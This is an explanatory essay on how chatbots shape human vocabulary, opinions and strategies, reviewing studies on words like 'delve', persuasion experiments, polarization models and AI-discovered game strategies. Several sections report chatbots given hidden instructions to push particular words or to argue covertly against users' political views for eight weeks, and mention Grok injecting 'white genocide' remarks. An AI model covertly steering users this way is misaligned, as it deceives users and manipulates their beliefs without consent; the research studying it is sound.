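Podcasts cannot show how a word passes from a chatbot into someone's speech, so in April 2026 the team had 496 people play a guessing game with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw six pictures, questioned the chatbot to work out which one it was describing, and then described the same picture aloud. The chatbot had hidden instructions to stick to one randomly chosen word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup" or "repair" and "fix".

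After three minutes of number and spatial puzzles, participants described three new pictures for an imagined future player. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time, its synonym 23% of the time, and neither in the remaining cases. When they later had to choose one of the two words for a picture, they picked the chatbot's in 63% of cases. Random assignment rules out the possibility that the chatbot was merely reflecting how these people already spoke.

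Only 15 participants (3%) identified the pattern when asked whether they had noticed anything about the chatbot's language. So people can lose track of a word's source within minutes, faster than participants in Zindulka and colleagues' memory test lost track of the source of ideas. Those who never noticed that the chatbot kept saying "mug" could not later recall it as the word's source.

The gap between 58% and 23% overstates the effect of an ordinary conversation, because it compares people the chatbot pushed towards "mug" with people it pushed towards "cup". The effect is perhaps half as large when compared with no push at all. The three-minute delay was also short. The participants were still playing the same kind of game, in which it makes sense to keep using words that have worked, and they had already said many of the words aloud.

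*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) compared real ChatGPT conversations with conversations between people and found that people adjusted their wording to ChatGPT about as much as they did to one another. ChatGPT, however, picked up its users' nouns more than three times as readily as they picked up its nouns. When a user and a chatbot end a conversation with the same vocabulary, more of it probably came from the user.

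### One source with many listeners

Most podcast guests who said "delve" had probably come across it in several places, including other people's speech. To explore how far one source can spread a word this way, the team simulated 2,000 speakers, each linked to about six others. At each step, a speaker copies a word from a random contact. One time in 200, the speaker instead chooses independently, with a 10% chance of picking the favoured word, so about 10% of speakers use it without outside influence. The researchers then added a hub that always uses the favoured word and linked it to between 0.5% and 10% of the speakers.

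The hub made the word much more common than a single equally stubborn speaker with six contacts did, even among people with no link to the hub. If the hub reaches 2% of speakers, and each of them has seven contacts including the hub, about one copying decision in 350 goes to the hub. The hub can still have a large effect because speakers in this simulation very rarely give up a word. In a rough calculation that ignores who is linked to whom, the two effects balance when about 43% of people use the word. If speakers chose afresh ten times as often, the same hub would raise the word's share from 10% to only about 15%.

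This is the same balance between supply and loss as in the mathematical model at the start. The simulation shows that a chatbot can influence people who never use it, but the strength of that influence depends on a forgetting rate that the team chose rather than measured.

### Why "delve" fell

By early 2026, the frequency of "delve" in speech had fallen back to its level before the rise. Its use in writing also rose and fell. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) counted words in 44 years of papers from CHI, a large conference on how people use computers. "Delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026.

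One explanation is that people began to avoid the word once they knew it was associated with ChatGPT. In April 2024, the programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that "delve" was attracting a lot of attention as a possible sign of ChatGPT. The investor Paul Graham had just called it a sign of bad writing, which annoyed many Nigerians, whose formal English has a slightly different vocabulary. The stigma therefore also affected people who had learned the word long before chatbots existed.

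The other explanation is that OpenAI's language models stopped producing "delve". When GPT-3.5 Turbo edited abstracts from the preprint server arXiv, the odds that an abstract contained the word rose about 380-fold. They rose about 100-fold with GPT-4 Turbo and 40-fold with GPT-4o. GPT-5 multiplied the odds by 0.7, which means it removes the word more often than it adds it.

The mathematical model can show how these two causes would differ. In its terms, avoidance makes the content bias $s$ negative, while a change in the language model cuts off the supply. With both supply and bias, the share of people using a word in the next round is

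$$p' = h + (1-h)(1-m)\,\frac{p(1+s)}{1+ps}$$

As before, we assume that the language model accounts for 1% of copying ($h = 0.01$) and that 5% of copies between people fail ($m = 0.05$). A neutral word then holds steady at 17%. Suppose people start to avoid the word, so $s$ drops to −0.20, or the language model stops supplying it, or both.

| Change | Share after 5 rounds | Share in the long run |
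|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 17% |
| The language model stops using the word | 13% | Falls to zero |
| People avoid the word | 8% | 4% |
| Both | 5% | Falls to zero |

With these numbers, avoidance reduces use of the word faster, but it cannot eliminate the word while the language model keeps producing it. If the language model stops producing the word, its use in speech falls slowly, and only by the amount the language model had added. Here it would fall to zero, because the calculation assumes that nobody used the word before. A real word like "delve" would return to its old level, and only avoidance would push it well below that.

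The table of podcast results seems to favour avoidance, since all five recent estimates are below zero. But the evidence is weak, because only the sample across all categories has an interval that excludes zero, and "delve" had never clearly risen in that sample. The estimates also rely on the comparison words to stand in for "delve" more than three years after the last data used to choose them.

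Timing might help to separate the two causes. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve", "intricate" and similar words started to become less frequent in arXiv abstracts in April 2024, just after other researchers had named several of them as signs of AI. Geng and Trotta argue that the words' bad reputation was the main cause, because GPT-4o did not come out until May. However, the version of GPT-4 Turbo that Yakura's team tested, which had a weaker preference for "delve", dates from 9 April. Users of the free ChatGPT still had GPT-3.5 then, so reputation is still a slightly better explanation for the first drop.

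Comparing words also suggests that reputation affects which ones writers drop. Three of the words that fell back in the CHI papers along with "delve" ("intricate", "realm" and "showcase") appear in some form on two widely cited lists from spring 2024. "Underscore", "emphasize" and "nuance" are on neither list, and all three stayed common. "Underscore" even rose further, from 0.83 uses per 10,000 words in 2024 to 1.23 in 2026. Geng and Trotta found that "significant" also kept rising, perhaps because it is too common to make anyone suspicious.

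Even this does not settle the matter, because OpenAI's staff could read the same lists. Writers can also change what ChatGPT gives them. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o mini not to use four of the notorious words, it used them much less but didn't stop altogether. An author who adds such an instruction is both avoiding the word and making ChatGPT produce it less often, so people who read the resulting paper also see it less.

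People may also avoid these words less in speech than in writing. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" kept their gains in podcasts, although "meticulous" and "showcase" were on the lists and "showcase" fell back in the CHI papers. Writers can remove embarrassing words from a draft before anyone sees it, but speakers have to catch themselves in mid-sentence, and "delve" may have been the only word famous enough for them to do that.

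### Were the words already rising?

ChatGPT may have sped up changes that were already happening. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek raise this objection in *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), after a smaller study of 17 podcasts, mostly about science and technology. They compared 22 million words of mostly unscripted talk from before and after 2022. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common, five of them by a statistically significant margin, and six became less common. Weighted together, use of the 20 words rose by about 23%, while 87 of their synonyms showed no reliable change.

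"Delve" rose by 47%, from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words. This is close to the 44% that Yakura's team found, but the word is so rare that the increase could be due to chance. At 150 words a minute, a listener would hear it about once in 38 hours of talk before 2022 and once in 26 hours afterwards.

The two studies disagree on some words, such as "crucial", which had one of the clearest gains in the larger study but fell by a quarter in Anderson and colleagues' count. Anderson and colleagues had no synthetic control, so a word that was already declining could fall in their count even if ChatGPT had slowed the decline. Their sample is also unbalanced by word count. They took equal numbers of episodes from each show before and after 2022, but Lex Fridman's episodes got longer, so his podcast's share of the words rose from about a fifth to almost a third. In the larger study, no show supplied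 more than 0.5% of the episodes.

Their main point does not depend on these figures. Many of the words ChatGPT overuses were already becoming more common before 2022. The people who rated its answers during training may have liked those words for the same reasons as everyone else. If so, the words might have kept spreading without ChatGPT, as "awesome" and "touch base" did in the 2000s. CHI paper titles fit this account. The share containing at least one of 15 verbs associated with AI stayed below 4% until 2019, then reached 6% in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and 14.7% in 2025.

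The synthetic control answers part of the objection. Its comparison words had followed the same path as "delve" for six years, so a continuing trend would appear in both and leave no gap. But new words often spread slowly at first and then speed up, and if that acceleration happened to begin in late 2022, it would look like an effect of ChatGPT. This is quite possible for one word, but less likely for most of the 36 highest-scoring words at once and for similar words in other languages. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that words for ideas such as "emphasize" and "innovative" became more common in news writing in most of these languages after ChatGPT's release, while matched words did not. Journalists can use ChatGPT directly, so this is evidence about timing more than about how people speak.

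Amplification is therefore the most plausible explanation for many of the words, and it is still a form of influence. In the mathematical model, it corresponds to a word with a positive content bias that would have spread anyway, but that also receives a supply from outside, which helps it through the slow early rounds. Even people who never use a chatbot now encounter these words. The Pew Research Center found that AI-typical vocabulary on English-language web pages rose from 12 to 26 uses per 10,000 words between early 2023 and early 2026.

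### From words to framings

Anderson and colleagues worry about "seep-in", their term for people picking up a language model's habits through repeated exposure without ever preferring them. They suggest that social and political beliefs could seep in the same way. The podcast evidence doesn't bear on this directly, because a speaker can use "delve" when arguing for or against a road charge.

Words are also easier to pick up than framings. Saying "mug" instead of "cup" takes little effort and doesn't contradict anything the speaker believes, whereas the queue framing of the road charge has to compete with opinions people already hold. ChatGPT used "delve" on almost any subject, so its users met the word often, but they would meet the queue framing only if they asked about road charges. Even if 12 rounds of a game can change what people call a mug, 12 conversations may not change how they think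 about traffic. The experiments with slanted writing assistants are better evidence of whether language models change how people think, because they measured opinions.

A framing is harder than a word to trace to ChatGPT, though. People could turn against "delve" because it was easy to recognise and somebody had put it on a list. The remark that drivers already pay in hours contains no word that listeners would associate with ChatGPT, so it could become common without provoking the same reaction.

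## Persuasive chatbots in single conversations and over eight weeks

A company could deliberately spread a framing by adding a line to its chatbot's instructions, whereas OpenAI did not set out to make podcasters say "delve". In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or sinus treatments. Such remarks would be harder to notice if the chatbot were instructed to wait until the conversation touched on the right subject and then add only a sentence or two. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much this could achieve in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

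### Eight weeks of covert argument

The researchers built a chatbot app on two language models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. For four weeks, participants used it for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks. In one group of 1,422, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The other two groups kept the ordinary chatbot. At the end of the eight weeks, one of those two groups, with 632 people, had a single openly persuasive conversation with the chatbot about basic income, while everyone else chatted with it about autumn.

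The covert chatbot was to look for openings in conversations about jobs, money, taxes or automation, and to raise basic income at most once per conversation. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it comes up naturally in many everyday conversations and few Americans have firm opinions about it.

Eight weeks with the covert chatbot moved opinions towards its side by 0.034 standard deviations (95% interval from 0.000 to 0.069), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In an imagined vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert chatbot would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The tenfold difference on the full scale is the safer comparison, because the interval for the covert effect on the vote runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

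### How rarely the subject came up

The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of its conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of its users had seen no mention of it. The researchers then added an economic news story and some suggested topics to everyone's home screen, but 40% of the covert group still never encountered the subject. The average user saw about two mentions in eight weeks, and some of those were weak because the chatbot often conceded the benefits of basic income before arguing against it.

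The rarity of arguments explains only part of the gap. The secret instruction raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If all of them had moved as far as people did after the open conversation, the average effect would have been about half of 0.36, or 0.18 standard deviations. The actual effect was a fifth of that. About half the group never heard an argument, which accounts for a factor of two in the tenfold gap. Those who did hear one were much less persuaded by it, which accounts for the remaining factor of five.

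A passing remark is probably a weak form of persuasion. The sentences about basic income had a median length of 54 words per covert conversation, against 212 in the open one. Hearing more remarks did not seem to persuade users more. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further. Some of the effect may also have worn off before the final survey. People whose conversations had offered an opening in the previous 24 hours had moved by 0.099 standard deviations, although the researchers did not choose these people at random.

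In the mathematical model at the start, the language model's influence depends on its share of the messages on a subject. Two remarks in eight weeks could be a large share of everything a Californian hears about basic income. The share is smaller for an election, because voters hear about it everywhere and rarely ask a chatbot. In the last week of September 2026, with the midterms approaching, elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude.

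A company could tell its chatbot to persuade more forcefully, but users might notice. Even with the restrained instruction, they were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. People also resist persuasion they expect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot aimed to persuade them reduced its effect by 6.8 points.

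### AI against champion debaters

Once a conversation starts, language models are more persuasive than people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI and human persuaders argued for British policies in text chats with strangers, who weren't told whether they were talking to an AI or a person. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

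| Persuader | Shift in opinion on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Language models | About 13 |

The coaching let debaters reread their old conversations and see what the AI would have said at any point. They made more factual claims afterwards, but the improvement in their results could be due to chance.

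The language models lost their advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers held them to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Without those limits, the models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. The limits also cut the models' factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the human and AI conditions, the average number of claims predicted persuasion closely, while the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. People could barely tell when a partner was making things up.

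The chatbot's advantage over a human debater would mostly be lost the first time someone retold its case. A commuter who has read 37 claims about road charges can't recite them all to a friend at lunch. Listeners to the creation myths recalled about 14% of what they heard, and at that rate about five claims would reach the friend. With so few claims, delivered at human speed, the friend would hear an ordinary person's version of the case. That version might still include the framing, which takes only a sentence to state.

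### Changing minds and getting signatures

Repeating an argument to someone is an action, so an experiment that measures only opinions may predict it poorly. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects from nuclear weapons to the treatment of pigs, using their own names and email addresses. A conversation with a persuasive chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

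The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of language model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Giving people facts about the issue changed opinions most but raised signing least, by 16.2 points. Helping them make a concrete plan to act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the chatbot mix all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

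These correlations provide limited evidence, because the study compared only eight strategies and they differed little in how many signatures they won. With so few strategies, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The finding about facts is better supported because it comes from a comparison between randomly assigned strategies.

In an exploratory analysis, opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. If the same holds for talking about an issue, a chatbot might spread a framing more by giving existing supporters a reason to speak up than by converting people, and a survey of opinions would miss that increase in talk.

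The experimenters who tested debaters also measured donations. People who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than people who had chatted about something else. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased donations by about 7 pence. The chatbot had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve, so facts can move people to act when they concern the action.

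### Reasons, stories and retelling

Chatbots give most of their answers without being told to persuade anyone. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) examines which persuasive techniques those answers contain. The researchers turned 40 Reddit posts into questions about marketing, politics, mental health and things people wanted explained simply. Language models played both the user and the chatbot, and the researchers compared the chatbot's answers with people's most popular replies to the same posts.

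Language models appealed to logic in 68.9% of their turns, and people did so in 22.6% of their replies. The models also used more evidence and more of a technique the paper calls framing, a narrower sense of the word than the one used so far. People appealed more often to negative emotions (by about 10 percentage points) and to personal experience (by about 8).

Nearly every answer from a language model (7,654 of 7,657) contained at least one technique, which mainly shows how broad the categories are. Giving any reason can count as an appeal to logic, and long answers have room for more techniques. The users were also simulated. The human replies are an unusual sample because other readers had voted them up, and some of the anger and personal testimony may be there because readers rewarded it.

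Readers' preferences are what matter, though, for predicting what people retell. They agree with the experiments on retelling, where negative, threatening and social material had an advantage and explanations of causes and effects had no reliable one. Content biases therefore seem to favour the kinds of appeal that people make over those that language models make. Nobody has tested this by comparing the two kinds of argument directly, but it would be easy to give two sets of transmission chains the same conclusion, supported by reasons in one set and by a story in the other.

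People may also add the story themselves, as the commuter did by putting the ring road in the letter. If so, the chatbot's reasons would persuade the commuter, but the friend would hear mostly about the ring road.

### How long the effects last

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) reported the first well-known result on whether persuasion by a chatbot lasts, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They had GPT-4 Turbo discuss a conspiracy theory with each of 2,190 people who believed in one. Belief fell by about 20% and was still down two months later. Later studies that used longer follow-ups or tested ordinary political opinions found that the effects faded much more.

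| What the AI argued about | Effect at first | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| A conspiracy theory | Belief about 20% lower | Still present after two months |
| Social media and mental health | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.10 after three weeks, 0.03 after nine |
| British policies | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after five to ten months |
| British policies, with human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, which could be zero |
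| Giving to Save the Children | About 21 pence in the pound | Not detectable after four and a half months |

The figures for social media come from a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which the chatbot praised social media to some users and gave others a balanced account. They had also planned to check whether the effects on views of basic income lasted, but dropped the follow-up survey because the covert effect was so small.

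If the effect on opinions about the British policies faded at a steady rate over ten months, it lost about 17% of what remained each month. The effect on opinions about social media lost about 16% a week over the first three weeks. The topics differ, so the comparison may mean little, but it would fit an effect that mostly disappears within weeks while a small part remains. The conspiracy theories may have been different because people were told specific facts about a specific event and, unlike supporters of a policy, would not keep hearing both sides from other people.

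Eight weeks after the chatbot in the social media experiment stopped praising social media, its users' views on whether social media does more good than harm had returned to normal. But they were still about a tenth of a standard deviation less inclined to say that scientists agree it is harmful. This belief lasted better than the others, but it was one of five questions in an analysis the researchers had not registered in advance, so the result could be due to chance. Still, people can easily repeat a claim about what scientists think long after the feeling that went with it has gone.

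These figures are not estimates of the loss rate $m$ in the mathematical model, because a person's support for road charges can drift back to its earlier level while they still describe traffic as a queue.

### Whether persuaded people repeat the arguments

Nobody has measured how often people persuaded by a chatbot repeat its arguments to others, or whether those others find them convincing. An earlier version of the study by Costello and colleagues reported that participants became more willing to challenge other believers in their conspiracy theory, but the survey only asked what they intended to do.

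A few experiments come close to testing whether people pass a chatbot's arguments on to others. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants discussed a topic for five minutes with a chatbot that offered them supporting arguments, then debated the same topic with a person. That person was following a script for the researchers, so the experiment could not show whether an argument persuaded a real listener. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), a bot introduced missing arguments into group discussions. Participants voiced roughly 10% more distinct arguments as a result, but everyone in the group could read what the bot had written. Other studies, such as *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), trace persuasion through networks made up entirely of language models, so they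 cannot show how arguments spread among people.

This missing number matters more than how persuasive the first conversation was, because a small initial effect could grow if people passed the framing on faster than they dropped it.

The eight-week experiment could not have detected such growth. Its participants were spread across three states with tens of millions of people, so anyone they talked to was almost certainly outside the study. The chatbot also argued for basic income with some users and against it with others, whereas a company with an agenda would argue for one side. A future version could survey the people who live with the participants. If housemates who had never used the chatbot changed their views in the same direction as the participants, that would be evidence that its influence had spread.

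### Tailored messages and reworded ones

A chatbot that adapts to each user could also split a population. In *Cultural, Structural, and Mediated Routes to Polarization in a Nonlinear Mean-Field Model*, Michaud and Jansson (2026) compare a language model that tailors messages to the person receiving them with one that rewords each message for its sender before it is combined with everyone else's. In their mathematical model, it makes a large difference whether the change happens before or after messages are combined.

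Suppose opinions on the road charge run from −1 to 1, with drivers and cyclists at equal distances $d$ on either side of zero. Both groups hear the same mixture of messages, which averages zero because the two sides cancel out. Without a chatbot, both groups would therefore drift towards zero.

Now a chatbot summarises the mixture for each reader and leans towards what that reader already thinks. Let $\tau$ be the weight it gives to the reader's own position, from 0 to 1, and let $\beta$ be how strongly the delivery amplifies the result. Each group then receives a message on its own side of the debate, at a distance from the middle of

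$$r = \tanh(\beta\tau d)$$

The function tanh leaves small numbers almost unchanged and keeps large ones below 1. Each group moves towards the message it receives, so a small gap grows if $\beta\tau$ is greater than 1 and closes if $\beta\tau$ is less than 1.

If $\beta = 2$ and a group is at 0.10, then with $\tau = 0.25$ messages reach it at about 0.05 and pull it back towards the middle. With $\tau = 0.75$, they reach it at about 0.15 and push it outwards. This continues until the groups settle at about 0.86 on opposite sides, even though they have heard the same sources throughout.

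Next suppose only the writers use the chatbot. It doubles the strength of every post before the posts are mixed, so drivers at 0.10 write as if they were at 0.20, and cyclists do the same on the other side. The posts still cancel out, so both groups receive a message at zero and drift toward each other, however extreme the individual posts are.

Rewording can split the groups only if each already hears more from its own side. Let $\eta$ be the share of the difference between the groups' messages that survives mixing, where 0 means that everyone hears the same mixture, and let $a$ be the factor by which rewording strengthens a mild message. The general condition for a small gap to grow is

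$$\beta\,[\tau + (1-\tau)\,\eta a] > 1$$

With no tailoring, this reduces to $\beta\eta a > 1$. Suppose $\beta$ is 1.2 and half of the difference survives ($\eta = 0.5$). The product is 0.6 without rewording, but if rewording doubles the strength of each message ($a = 2$), it rises to 1.2 and the groups move apart. If $\eta$ is zero, no amount of rewording will move them apart.

Since $\tau$ cannot exceed 1, tailoring alone can split the groups only if $\beta$ is above 1. This means the chatbot has to return people's opinions to them in a stronger form. It can push less when people already give more weight to messages they agree with, because their bias adds to the effect of tailoring.

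A growing gap also does not guarantee a lasting split. With $\beta = 2$, a split first becomes possible at $\tau = 0.5$, but it is unstable below about $\tau = 0.62$, where a slight imbalance sends both groups to the same side. Above that value, the population can end up divided or in agreement, depending on where it starts.

Michaud and Jansson used no data, and nobody has measured $\tau$ or $\beta$ for a real chatbot. Experiments have also produced conflicting results on whether personalised messages persuade better than general ones. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, AI help made writers' opinions look more extreme, which is some evidence of rewording. The covert chatbot in the eight-week experiment did adapt to its users, but in the opposite direction, arguing against basic income with supporters and for it with opponents. If it had been more persuasive, it would have brought the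 two sides closer together.

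## A machine's strategy passed through generations of people

The persuasion experiments mostly study only the person who talked to the chatbot. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) followed a machine's discovery through four generations of learners, only the first of which could learn from the machine directly. The discovery was a strategy for playing a game, so unlike a framing it could be scored. The experiment is the clearest test so far of whether people keep what they learned from a machine once it is no longer available.

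### Losing early to win later

Each puzzle was a network of 12 stops joined by links, and a player made ten moves along the links, gaining or losing points with each one. The best links within easy reach were worth 200 points, so a player who went back and forth along them could earn up to 2,000 (10 × 200). To reach links worth 400 points, a player first had to make three moves that lost 50 points each. This route could earn up to 2,650 (3 × −50 plus 7 × 400), but a player who took it would trail the cautious player until the seventh move. Players saw only the links leading out of stops they had reached, so they could not plan backwards from the big rewards, and anyone who gave up after one or two losing moves saw only the losses.

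The machine players were small neural networks that learned by trial and error. At first they also settled on the cautious strategy, but they found the better one within about five minutes, after practising on 1,000 of the task's networks. People got through six in the same time and became more reluctant to accept losses as they played. One participant wrote, "Picking the negative point options makes no sense, after all."

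The 1,155 participants formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 populations, machines took three of the eight places in the first generation, and the other 15 had only people. From the second generation on, players practised on two networks and then saw the average scores of five randomly chosen players from the previous generation. They picked one of these players to learn from, watched that player solve four networks, repeated the moves and tried the same networks alone. Finally, they solved four new networks for the next generation to watch. Because the networks kept changing, learners had to pick up a general rule rather than memorise a route. Participants knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

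Of the 600 people in the 15 all-human populations, one found the better strategy unaided and four others then learned it. The other 14 populations never found it. In 9 of the 15 mixed populations, people used the machines' strategy in every later generation, while the other six lost it. The researchers counted a generation as having the strategy if its best player averaged more than 2,000 points. This test is lenient because only one of the eight players has to meet it.

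The players' written descriptions better show how common the strategy was. About 40% of learners in the mixed populations described accepting losses on purpose, compared with 2% in the all-human ones. The researchers did not show these descriptions to later players, so most learners must have worked out the rule by watching and trying it.

The mixed populations' lead over the all-human populations shrank from 405 points in the first generation of learners to 229 in the last. The mixed populations' average fell from about 1,887 to 1,815, while the all-human average rose from about 1,482 to 1,586. So more than half of the narrowing came from the all-human populations improving, and one of them had found the strategy on its own.

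Learners showed a strong success bias, choosing the highest scorer on offer 86.7% of the time. In the mixed populations, 90% of the first learners chose a machine. By the last generation, every player in those populations had learned from a machine, either directly or through earlier learners, even in the six populations that had lost the machines' strategy. A record of who learned from whom would therefore have overstated how much of the strategy survived.

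### Three conditions for outlasting the machine

Brinkmann and colleagues propose that a machine's discovery can outlast the machine if people are unlikely to find it themselves, are able to learn it, and can see that it works better. They explored these conditions in a simulation with 20 generations of 20 players.

Simulated people had ten tries each and spent about 1% of them on moves that look bad at first. If such a try finds the strategy once in 1,000 times, the chance that any of 400 people finds it is about 4%. A machine with 10,000 tries, half of them on such moves, will find it more than 99% of the time. If the strategy is much easier to find than this, people discover it without the machine, and the machine makes no lasting difference.

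A strategy that people struggle to learn dies out once the machines are removed, however good it is. Outside the simulation, people may keep using the machine without acquiring its skill. The researchers cite AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists have not yet gained new intuitions about how proteins fold from its predictions.

The third condition fails if learners mostly ignore scores, or if luck affects the scores too much. A strategy that is hard to find and to learn then disappears if only the first generation includes machines. If every generation includes machines, learners' ability to pick out the best player matters less, because the machines keep reintroducing the strategy.

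A short calculation shows why visible scores make such a difference. Let $p$ be the share of one generation that uses the strategy, and let $\lambda$ be the chance that someone who picks a user of the strategy as a source learns it. (In the mathematical model at the start, $\lambda$ would be $1-m$.) Learners who always pick the best of five players will find a user of the strategy unless all five lack it. In a large population, the share in the next generation is then

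$$p' = \lambda\,[1-(1-p)^5]$$

If learners pick at random, it is only

$$p' = \lambda p$$

When the strategy is rare, the first formula gives about $5\lambda p$. Success bias gives each user about five pupils instead of one, so a rare strategy can spread if more than a fifth of pupils learn it. Under random choice, it declines whenever any pupils fail to learn it.

In the last pilot study, nine of 20 people used the strategy without error after simple programs demonstrated it, which suggests a $\lambda$ of roughly 0.45. At that value, the share of people using the strategy settles at 42% with success bias, close to the 40% who described it in writing. With random choice, the share would fall from three in eight at the start to about 1.5% after four generations.

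The agreement is partly luck, because the calculation underestimates how easily populations lost the strategy. Even after allowing for chance losses in groups of eight, it predicts that fewer than one of the 15 mixed populations would lose the strategy, but six did. People probably demonstrated the strategy less cleanly than the programs had, which would make it harder to learn and its advantage harder to see. The 2,000-point threshold may also have missed people who used the strategy imperfectly.

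The researchers adjusted the task over ten rounds of pilot studies until it met their conditions, so nine out of 15 is not an estimate of how often machine discoveries last in general. In an early version, only four of ten people could reproduce the strategy even with written instructions. In a simpler version, most people learned it, but some also found it without help. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–Machine Cultural Evolution* describes an earlier experiment published in 2022, in which people imitated a better strategy from an algorithm but later learners did not take it up. Machines may therefore make a lasting difference only within a narrow range of difficulty.

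### Go and chess

Professional Go provides evidence from outside the laboratory. In May 2017, the Chinese champion Ke Jie surprised commentators in a match against AlphaGo by playing on a corner's "3-3 point" on the seventh move. According to *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (The World of Chinese, 2017), players usually saved this move for later, and only AlphaGo was known to use it in the opening. AlphaGo had played 60 online games that January, so Ke had examples to copy.

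Professional Go players made better decisions after AlphaGo, and copying explains only part of the improvement. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) compared 5.8 million moves with those that a superhuman program would have chosen. About 40% matched the program's choice, but the remaining moves also improved after 2016. Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from the program's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would be of little use. Before AlphaGo, the first move in a game to break with every recorded sequence was usually worse than other moves, but that difference later shrank by about 85%.

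Players still memorise sequences. In Lantz's *Go Lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse discusses a 2026 match in which Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, beat the program KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap. In the second game, Shin played a long, complicated corner sequence from memory, having learned the answers from KataGo itself. But Morse thinks the main lesson players took from AI was the general principle that they can break off any standard sequence early if another part of the board matters more.

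Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, found a similar change in style. They measured how strongly the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another, so that one move can affect several of them. Professionals have sustained more of this interdependence since AlphaGo, but they have not adopted the stone-placement habits that distinguish a mixed group of Go programs from people. The increase began after 2008, when weaker programs were already improving, peaked in 2016–2019, and then settled above the old level. As with some of the words that ChatGPT uses often, AI may have sped up a change that had already begun.

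In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) analyzes 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. The mix of opening moves changed unusually fast in 2018, but the pace soon returned to its level before AlphaGo. Players had introduced far more new openings in the 1930s. Beheim concludes that AlphaGo's play would have seemed totally alien to players of the feudal era, but was not necessarily revolutionary by 2016. Later programs that learned without human games also arrived at many of the openings people already used, which suggests that some of the agreement between people and machines comes from independent discovery.

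AI may still have had a lasting influence on openings. Beheim's measure compares each period with the one before, so it would also return to normal if players had adopted new openings and kept them. His main analysis covers only the first two moves, so it would miss an innovation like Ke's at move seven. A separate map of the first 50 moves showed some expansion of existing openings after AlphaGo, but no new families.

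*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) directly tested whether chess experts can learn a machine's ideas. The researchers searched the internal workings of the program AlphaZero for patterns behind its plans, and kept those that were absent from human games and helped another AI system choose moves. They showed examples to four top grandmasters. In one position, most players would continue an attack near the enemy king, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. After studying the examples, the grandmasters chose AlphaZero's moves more often in positions built on the same ideas. Four exceptional players are a small sample, and the study did not test whether they could teach anyone else.

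Explanations could make such ideas easier to learn, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that AI models can now explain their actions in English. Neither game can show whether machine strategies would last without machines, because professionals still train with machines. The network experiment could test this because it included machines only in the first generation.

### When there is no score

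Even in Go, where every game has a winner, players do not judge moves by results alone. Beheim describes a move that was popular by the early 1990s and had a respectable win rate. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the century, called it poor, and it soon disappeared from professional play. The effect of one move on the result is hard to see among a hundred other moves, so players had reason to trust an expert's opinion.

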